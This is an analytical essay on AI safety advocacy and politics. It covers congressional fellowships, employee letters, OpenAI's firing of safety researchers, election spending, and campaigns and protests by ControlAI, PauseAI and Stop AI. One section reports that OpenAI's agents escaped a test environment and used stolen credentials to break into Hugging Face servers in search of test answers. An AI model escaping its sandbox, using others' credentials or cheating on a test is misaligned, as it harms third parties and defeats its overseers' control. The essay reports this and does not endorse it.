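These comparisons show that Horizon is not unusual, but not whether the practice is acceptable. In 2016, for example, the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 to a fellow who helped a Senate committee with an energy bill that the society supported. POGO thought this appeared to break Senate rules. The case against a Horizon fellow who works on AI is similar, except that Open Philanthropy's main interest was preventing a catastrophe rather than making a profit. The Senate's rule refers to the interests of a "company or industry",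 and its drafters may have had lobbyists in mind rather than donors with a cause. Voters have reason to care about both kinds of influence, because a sincere donor can be wrong and may push harder than one who only wants a return on an investment.

Horizon has grown since 2023. Its critics were at first mostly researchers who thought the fellows would neglect present harms, but by 2025 conservatives were also complaining. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices and noted that some had worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists favour. After hosting a fellow, Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for such chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow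 had helped with it. A source close to Horizon said the fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI.

For its 2027 group, Horizon added a senior fellowship that pays $190,000 or more and a faster route into federal agencies for experienced people. It also runs a programme for people who want to move into AI policy. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* advertises mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 for each participant. Olson thought private benefits of this kind could overcome free riding. They may also make participants reluctant to criticise the people who helped them enter the field.

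### The case for working quietly

Congress needs help understanding AI. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found that no member of the House seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI. An aide who also covers farming and veterans may have a day to understand a bill that companies have spent months on. Max Katz, one of the first Horizon fellows, had a doctorate in physics and had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia before he joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office. Few Senate aides had that much technical experience, and Heinrich could not easily have hired someone like him on an ordinary salary.

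Privacy also makes it easier to be honest. A senator can admit to an aide that he doesn't understand how a company trains a model, and the aide can tell him that his favourite clause would not work. Neither would say these things at a hearing. Pugwash's participants valued closed meetings for the same reason. Officials would soon stop trusting an adviser who was also organising protests outside the building.

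Supporters of quiet work also fear polarisation. If one party takes up a cause loudly, the other may oppose it for that reason alone, and any resulting law may last only until the next election. Horizon's placements in both parties' offices suggest that a low profile helped it keep access to both.

But quiet influence did not keep effective altruism out of party politics. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attributes the attacks to the administration's wish to avoid AI regulation. Working quietly gave the movement's opponents something to expose, and few people knew enough about the movement to defend it. The attacks do not seem to have reassured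 people about AI, since 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll thought it posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Open campaigners such as ControlAI also complain that insiders soften their warnings to keep their access.

### What lasted and what did not

The best-documented success of this network came through RAND, a large research organisation whose head, Jason Matheny, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023, Matheny told his staff that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a major upcoming executive action. Within days, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Although Matheny had a reason to impress his staff, he was in a position to know whether RAND's work had informed these policies.

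Much of this did not last under the next president. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That May his administration dropped a Biden rule limiting chip exports to most of the world, and in December he agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China. Banks's bill got into the Senate's version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final text.

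Schumer's group of senators, which the fellows had seemed well placed to influence, produced a "roadmap" in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development and proposed few binding rules. This is evidence against the claim that the fellows had captured the Senate's work on AI. It also weakens the case that they achieved much there on extreme risk, although nobody can know what the senators would have written without them.

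A movement can obtain an executive order quickly through a few officials, but a new president can revoke it just as quickly. The atomic scientists' campaign of 1946 produced an Act of Congress, which the next president could not revoke alone. The fellows' careers may prove the most durable result, since most of them stayed in policy work whichever party was in power.

### How much power do company staff have?

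Unlike outside campaigners, employees can refuse to work. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield argued in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power because companies competed fiercely for a small number of them. His examples included Project Maven, a contract under which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it in 2018, some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

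The most dramatic use of this power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had helped to defeat the board that was meant to hold him to account. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

Belfield's argument may now apply less well. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing most of the code added to its own software. Employees who threaten to resign have less leverage if their employer needs fewer people, although the most senior researchers probably remain hard to replace.

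Employees at competing companies also have a free-rider problem. If Google's staff persuade their employer to refuse a military contract, OpenAI can take it. When Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter of support. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they argued that officials were playing the companies off against one another, which would work "if none of us know where the others stand". A joint letter helps because each signatory can see who else has signed.

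### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

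A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by 2 August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Nolan (2026) points out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

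They reasoned that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, even if every company would prefer that they all slow down together. A promise to slow down is worth little unless others can check it, so the tools would include ways to verify what each company was doing, as inspectors do under arms-control treaties.

About 4% of employees had signed on the first day. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a count by company:

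| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and its DeepMind unit | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Many employees may not have seen the statement in time, and most probably do not work on the models, so these shares are a poor measure of opinion. The signatories were unusually senior and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their seniority gave the statement weight, but it also made signing much safer than it had been for the Google staff of 2018, who were opposing their employer. The companies had little to do themselves, because the request was addressed to the government. Critics can fairly ask why executives who fear the race stay in it, and the signatories answer that leaving would not stop it.

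### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

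The researchers published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and an advisory council. They worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

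*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

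OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details publicly.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to be strict, since details of a recent break-in could help someone repeat it, and a company cannot let each employee decide which secrets to share. But permission to work with an outside investigator is of little use if staff cannot tell which conversations will get them fired. Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule in good faith and their colleagues may still have learned to say less to METR.

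OpenAI investigated the case, judged it and imposed the penalty, and the researchers could appeal only to bodies connected with OpenAI. An independent reviewer could read the messages in confidence and publish a finding. MIRI could have arranged a similar review of its secret research. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, who may publish their own reports, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

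### Who protects insiders, and who can question them?

The law gives company staff limited protection when they report dangers. A California law of 2025 bars developers of the most advanced AI from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after reporters exposed it. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then called on AI companies to let staff raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

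Employees who warn the public also need scrutiny, because they might misread a test, exaggerate a danger or disclose something that helps a hacker. It would help to designate a regulator to receive and check confidential evidence, so that the public would not have to choose between trusting the employee and trusting the company.

A government fellow can be dismissed by the host office or lose Horizon's funding, but voters cannot see the fellow's advice. They can still hold the senator a fellow advises responsible for the result. Publishing each fellow's sponsor, the sponsor's main donors and the bills the fellow worked on would help voters do this without exposing private conversations. POGO, which also places fellows in Congress, already publishes how much it pays them and which office they work for, and limits its contact with them to employment matters.

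### Money in the 2026 elections

Insiders also spent money on politics. Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI rules, launched in 2025 and announced more than $100 million in backing. Its main super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates, had taken in $75.8 million by the end of June 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tighter safety rules, was founded partly to oppose Leading the Future. Seven OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000 in total (Fearn, 2026), less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future.

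Super PACs on both sides must report to the Federal Election Commission the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. The public could therefore learn what the Brockmans had given, but OpenAI could also learn which of its employees were funding the opposition to its president. Political nonprofits generally do not have to name their donors publicly, so when one gives to a super PAC, the public record may show only the nonprofit's name.

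Both sides used these nonprofits. Leading the Future has one called Build American AI, whose director told a reporter that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his project. A spokesman for Leading the Future denied that it or any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Brockman had given personally. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes the dispute, which a public list of donors would probably have settled. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, and the gift is publicly known because Anthropic chose to announce it.

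Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published that month, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. A group can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, and a landslide helps whichever group backed more of the winning party's candidates. The results are therefore weak evidence that pro-safety money won seats, but better evidence that the industry's money failed to make support for AI regulation a serious handicap for candidates.

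## Public campaigns on extinction from AI

ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI share the insiders' fears about AI but are among their sharpest critics. All three tell the public that AI could kill everyone, and they want governments to restrain the companies building it. ControlAI briefs politicians, PauseAI organises volunteers for lawful protest and lobbying, and Stop AI's members block office doors and let the police arrest them.

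| | ControlAI | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Non-profit with paid staff | Dutch foundation with national and local groups, and a separate American organisation | Small protest group based around San Francisco |
| People | Fewer than 15 staff in 2025; over 200,000 on its mailing list | Over 2,000 in its online chat server; over 100 volunteers | Activists at a protest of just over 100 people in November 2026 |
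| Money | Donations | Donations and grants | Donations |
| Lawbreaking | Relies on lawful lobbying and publicity | Forbids it | Practises nonviolent civil disobedience |
| Main demand | An international ban on developing superintelligence | A pause on the most powerful AI until people know how to make it safe | A permanent ban on superintelligence |

PauseAI does not date its figures, and a chat server's membership may include many people who joined once and never came back.

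### Telling politicians about extinction

Gabriel Alfour designed ControlAI's strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan. The group's staff email lawmakers they have never met, brief those who reply on the risk of extinction, and ask each one to publicly support binding rules.

In February 2026 Alfour accused much of the AI safety world of having avoided talking openly about extinction for a decade. He wrote that groups that feared extinction talked to politicians about milder risks because they thought lawmakers would dismiss anything stronger. He called this tendency "the Spectre" and said it always led worried people to work that seemed more respectable, such as safety jobs at AI companies, model testing or positions at think tanks that rarely mentioned extinction.

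Alfour's evidence was ControlAI's record in Britain. In little more than a year, its staff had briefed over 150 lawmakers, 112 lawmakers had backed its campaign, and the House of Lords had held two debates, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium. Policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not be receptive to warnings about extinction. Alfour concluded that lawmakers hardly needed persuading, since they care about staying alive like everyone else, and that nobody had told them about the danger.

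ControlAI's meetings support the claim that lawmakers were unaware of the risk. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that, across more than 300 meetings, no one had ever explained the risk to most of the lawmakers. Most had not heard of the 2023 statement in which the heads of the leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The meetings are weaker evidence that safety groups deliberately kept quiet, because few of those groups were briefing ordinary MPs about anything. But this fits MIRI's complaint that other organisations agreed with it in private and softened the message in public.

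### What is a signature worth?

A reader on LessWrong counted only about 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters. The others sat in the Lords or in the devolved legislatures of Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The reader searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or remarks on other subjects, such as deepfakes and data centres. Lake's speech relied on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, a kind of work that Alfour had described as a distraction.

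The text that lawmakers sign is also milder than Alfour's argument, since they can sign it without predicting extinction or supporting a ban. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads want to reduce the risk of extinction. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

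The count had risen to 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 supporters at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's Effective Altruism Forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. In August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave the British figure as over 125 and also counted more than 30 lawmakers in Canada.

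ControlAI briefed British lawmakers who did not already support the campaign, and about half of them signed. The rate would probably fall if ControlAI briefed every lawmaker, because those who accept a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore an email.

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and ranked it at or near the top for speed. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. Zero Hour's total includes only Westminster, though, and on that basis ControlAI's rate was about 70. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. That is a good deal faster than ControlAI has recruited MPs, but the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a demand that 61% of the public already supported. ControlAI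 started with no contacts and about three people doing the work. The comparison's authors belong to a volunteer group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, as they disclosed.

The signatures took little time or money to collect, but it is less clear what they lead to. ControlAI also counts public declarations, written or spoken, in which a lawmaker it has briefed explicitly mentions extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. It had recorded 21 of these when it had about 120 British supporters.

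In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, with co-sponsors from three parties, that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills of this kind very rarely become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness. Sobel argued that his bill would force the government to reckon with the threat.

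Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban. That is about three-quarters of the number at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. If they were mostly the same people, many of those who signed the statement were also willing to support a ban. The government refused, saying a ban was not the right approach.

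Signatures can lead to a law. In Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005, 412 MPs signed a motion for a climate bill, the government announced one within 18 months, and Parliament passed it in 2008. But the campaign had wide support, since those MPs made up 64% of the Commons and around 200,000 people had written to their MPs.

Miotti and colleagues want to scale up the briefings. They estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of securing an international ban within a few years, and that $500 million would raise this to about 30%. Readers in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed to a footnote in which Miotti and colleagues admit that the probabilities come "mostly" from gut feeling. Miotti and colleagues also say that they can tell a new graduate to make one of their numbers go up without any danger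 that the graduate will be fooled about progress. This seems too confident. The graduate will know how many lawmakers have signed, but that number is a proxy for the real aim and can keep rising while governments do nothing.

### The argument over honesty

Alfour's essay was partly a moral argument. He thought that people who work on AI policy and believe there is a risk of extinction are being dishonest unless they make that belief abundantly clear. In response, readers brought up ControlAI's earlier campaign on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

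Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called that campaign misleading. He said it had exaggerated the harm and used statistics selectively, and he guessed that ControlAI mainly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied misleading anyone. He said the campaign's page was for the general public and its detailed arguments were in a separate report. He asked which passages had exaggerated the danger, and by how much.

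Outsiders cannot settle what ControlAI's motives were, but by Alfour's account it began with short campaigns on several subjects to start raising funds, and concentrated on extinction only after it had raised money to do so. It had faced the same pressure as the groups he was criticising, and for a while had responded similarly. Effective altruists had done something comparable when they talked publicly about poverty and discussed AI among themselves. ControlAI now talks only about extinction, which at least makes it easy for politicians to know what its staff want.

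The essay also distinguished people who speak plainly from people under the Spectre's influence. Alfour wrote that if readers' first instinct was to object that a signed statement isn't regulation, they were looking for reasons to discount strong evidence. He granted that the objection was fair but asked them to consider why it had occurred to them first. Wallis described a similar pattern in religious groups, whose members took outsiders' hostility as proof of their beliefs. One critic complained that the essay treated anyone who chose to work on testing AI models as morally corrupt, even though there was little evidence that ControlAI's approach worked better.

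### Should there be a mass movement?

ControlAI is open about its aims, but it mostly persuades politicians one at a time. Campaigners disagree about whether to also build a mass movement.

The researcher Anton Leicht argued against a mass movement for AI safety in September 2025. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he expected such a movement to be "captured by reductive overtones" and to promote misguided or unworkable proposals. People would join for many different reasons, and the policies that draw crowds, such as a halt to new data centres, might do little to prevent extinction. He also thought a popular campaign could squander AI safety's two main advantages, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Others worry more about polarisation. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, wants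 a broad movement but says it must avoid "at all costs" what happened to climate change in American politics.

In a 2025 report, Social Change Lab argued for a public movement on AI, describing most existing advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Because AI develops quickly and unpredictably, it argued, movements might be well placed to respond and to press companies and governments for the caution that the public wants. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, thinks the climate movement benefited from having many groups with different tactics and one overall goal. She cites Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. The experiments on radical flanks suggest that radical groups can help moderate ones, though the gains they found were small.

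Leicht's fear of capture has some support. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A coalition that followed its supporters' priorities might drop extinction first. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, draws the opposite lesson. He thinks that if extinction can't draw crowds, the people who fear it need allies who can, because Congress will listen to whichever groups turn up.

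Groups from left and right have already formed such alliances, at least to the extent of putting their names to a common text. The organisations listed on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include ControlAI and PauseAI alongside an American teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. A harder test would be whether they still insisted on measures against extinction if a legislature offered them, say, a child-safety law instead.

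The evidence on polarisation differs by country. ControlAI's British supporters include Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru politicians, among them a former Conservative minister for AI. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressive Democrats in the United States took up the cause before the midterm elections, and that Senator Bernie Sanders urged candidates to talk about it. Republicans may come to see a ban as a Democratic policy. But keeping quiet did not protect effective altruism from partisan attacks, so polarisation is a weaker argument for closed advocacy than it first appears.

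Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, fears that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would produce bad proposals because it would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem. His example is the dispute over how much water data centres use. Rogers replies that technical experts underestimate the public, and that some are rude about it. Neither offers much evidence, and no AI campaign has yet been large enough to test either claim.

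ControlAI's records provide one of the few direct comparisons between public pressure and private persuasion. Its British subscribers have sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these won over only five to ten of the 125 lawmakers who support its campaign. Briefings won over most of the rest. This suggests that private persuasion works better for collecting signatures, at least while few people are involved. It is weaker evidence about winning votes on a bill that would cost powerful companies money, where an MP might care more about constituents than about a well-argued briefing.

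Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign against the British slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. That campaign took twenty years from the founding of its main committee in 1787 to the Act that banned the trade, but ControlAI thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

### Recruits, video creators and money

PauseAI has struggled to get people who are worried about AI to attend protests. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that its protests are often very small because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". The Stop the AI Race march outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, compared with 5,000 at the first rally of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND).

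One reason may be that worried people have few personal ties to the groups. Extinction Rebellion also recruited strangers with a frightening message, but it invited them to join a local group that same evening. Much of PauseAI's activity happens on a chat server, where it is easy to read along without doing anything.

The campaigns use online video to reach a wider audience. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026), ControlAI collaborated with content creators on 14 videos, on channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, trains other creators to cover AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

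Viewers cannot tell from the word "collaboration" whether a creator was paid. Paying creators is ordinary advertising, and a paid creator may agree with the whole message. But viewers trust a favourite presenter partly because they assume the presenter chose the subject, so an undisclosed payment would conceal a funder from the people the campaign is meant to persuade. American rules on paid endorsements were written mainly for commercial products, which leaves much of the responsibility for disclosure with creators and sponsors. The investor Marc Andreessen has already dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda funded by "unaccountable dark money". Naming the sponsor at the start of each video would be an easy way to answer that charge.

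The street groups have very little money. In late 2025 PauseAI tried to raise €21,000 to give ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. It said this stipend could allow someone who volunteers for a few hours at weekends to become the leader of a local chapter. The salary of one Horizon fellow in Washington would pay for dozens of these stipends. Vael Gates, who surveyed grassroots groups in November 2026, also described a gap in their funding. There are exceptions. *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to PauseAI's American organisation from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Funders may reasonably doubt that small protests achieve much, but protests are likely to stay small while nobody has time to organise them.

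Some newcomers say they feel like outsiders in the AI safety world. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded the organisation behind the Frame Fellowship, told Transformer that he could not trust a solution designed without people like him. He also found that people in the field rarely try anything without firm proof it will work, which makes it hard to argue for recruiting differently. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023, compared the experts to "strangers from a foreign land". Few women work in the field, especially in technical jobs, although the Seismic Foundation found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. These few accounts don't show how many newcomers leave because they feel like outsiders.

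### Hunger strikes and blocked doors

Because the movement is small, some activists look for tactics that need only one person. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He had attended a brief PauseAI protest and thought the company could too easily ignore it. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic in San Francisco for about a month, and a few others joined in Britain, the Bay Area and India. They targeted companies, whereas hunger strikers in the climate movement have usually addressed governments.

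Trazzi later organised the Stop the AI Race march. The marchers asked the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if everyone else did too. This demand is hard to chant, but it addresses the companies' main excuse for not pausing, which is that their competitors would continue. A company would have to pause only if its competitors made the same promise.

More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company first sold shares to the public. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports another protest in New York. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train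 their successors.

Four days later Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike at the same building. He had reached his tenth day on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he set eight conditions and said that meeting any one of them would end the strike. The conditions vary enormously in difficulty. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists demands that Anthropic stop developing AI altogether, or spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Another demand is for a warning that AI might kill everyone.

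Anthropic could meet that last demand without any agreement from its rivals. It had already given investors a similar warning, and Callender wanted everyone else to get one too. Pho found the warning in the documents for Anthropic's share sale, which said that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic included it because companies selling shares must disclose what could go wrong.

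Pho observed that AI safety advocates describe the danger as urgent, yet few are willing to take drastic measures. Someone who is certain of the danger can still think that blocking a door will not reduce it, so this reluctance need not mean, as critics sometimes suggest, that advocates don't believe their own warnings. PauseAI forbids illegal acts, which keeps it acceptable to legislators and to supporters who cannot risk a criminal record. Stop AI accepts the disadvantages of breaking the law because arrests attract reporters, a view the Committee of 100 also took in 1961.

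### Threats, an attack and how groups responded

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat. Early reports described him as a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI said he had assaulted a colleague who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group feared he might get a weapon, so it blocked his access to the funds, warned the police and expelled him. PauseAI also condemned violence.

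Stop AI's members noticed the change because they worked closely with him, and they had a rule of nonviolence to hold him to. They could take away his membership and the money but could not control what he did next, so telling the police mattered more than expelling him.

PauseAI had much less chance to intervene before an attack in the early hours of 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

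PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". If someone posts on a group's open server less than twice a month on average, that is weak evidence that the group influenced them. An open group cannot vet everyone who reads its messages, but its moderators can remove threats, and outsiders can read what people said to one another in the public record.

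It is harder to say whether the warnings encourage violence. A person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may think almost anything is justified. Transformer points out that decades of frightening messages about the climate have not led to the violence against oil executives one might expect, and argues that a movement gives angry people an alternative to violence. The Earth Liberation Front's arsons complicate this comparison, although the group's guidelines told members to avoid hurting anyone. A single attack cannot show how common such violence will be, and many people outside the AI safety world cheered it online for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

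Groups also police their members' language. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later. Transformer reports that clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by setting fire to the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down. A group can protect its reputation by dismissing someone, but it cannot remove that person from a movement that anyone can join, and Sherman now runs his own nonprofit.

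### Who can question the campaigners?

Lawmakers are well placed to question ControlAI, because they meet its staff and know what it wants from them. They can also withdraw their names from its list of supporters. The public can read that list, the statement and the proposed law, but cannot see what staff tell politicians in private. British ministers must publish their meetings with outside groups but ordinary MPs need not, so the public must largely rely on ControlAI for the number of briefings it has given. In the ministers' records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

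ControlAI seems less open about its money than about its aims. Miotti's summary of its 2025 results names no funders. Particle News' *More than 100 UK lawmakers urge binding controls on frontier AI* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a backer. In the German Bundestag's lobby register, ControlAI listed donations as its main source of income and reported no spending on lobbying between February and December 2025, perhaps because its work in Germany had barely begun. A politician would have to ask ControlAI whether the campaign depends on one rich donor. The 200,000 people on its mailing list have no vote on its strategy, though they can unsubscribe.

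PauseAI has been a registered foundation with Dutch charity status since February 2024, and must publish certain information to keep its tax advantages. Under Dutch law a foundation has no members, so the people on its chat server have no legal right to choose its board. Responsibility is also divided between PauseAI and PauseAI US, and most outsiders will not know which of them organised a given protest. When PauseAI asked for donations, it described PauseAI US as a distinct entity with its own leaders and approach. One reader objected that donors could not judge PauseAI without understanding PauseAI US, because the two had developed together.

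Stop AI's members are accountable to the courts for their actions at office doors. The four people arrested in November received tickets and court dates, and a judge can hear their reasons before deciding on a penalty. Neither a court nor a committee can call off Callender's strike, because it breaks no obvious law and he sets its terms himself.
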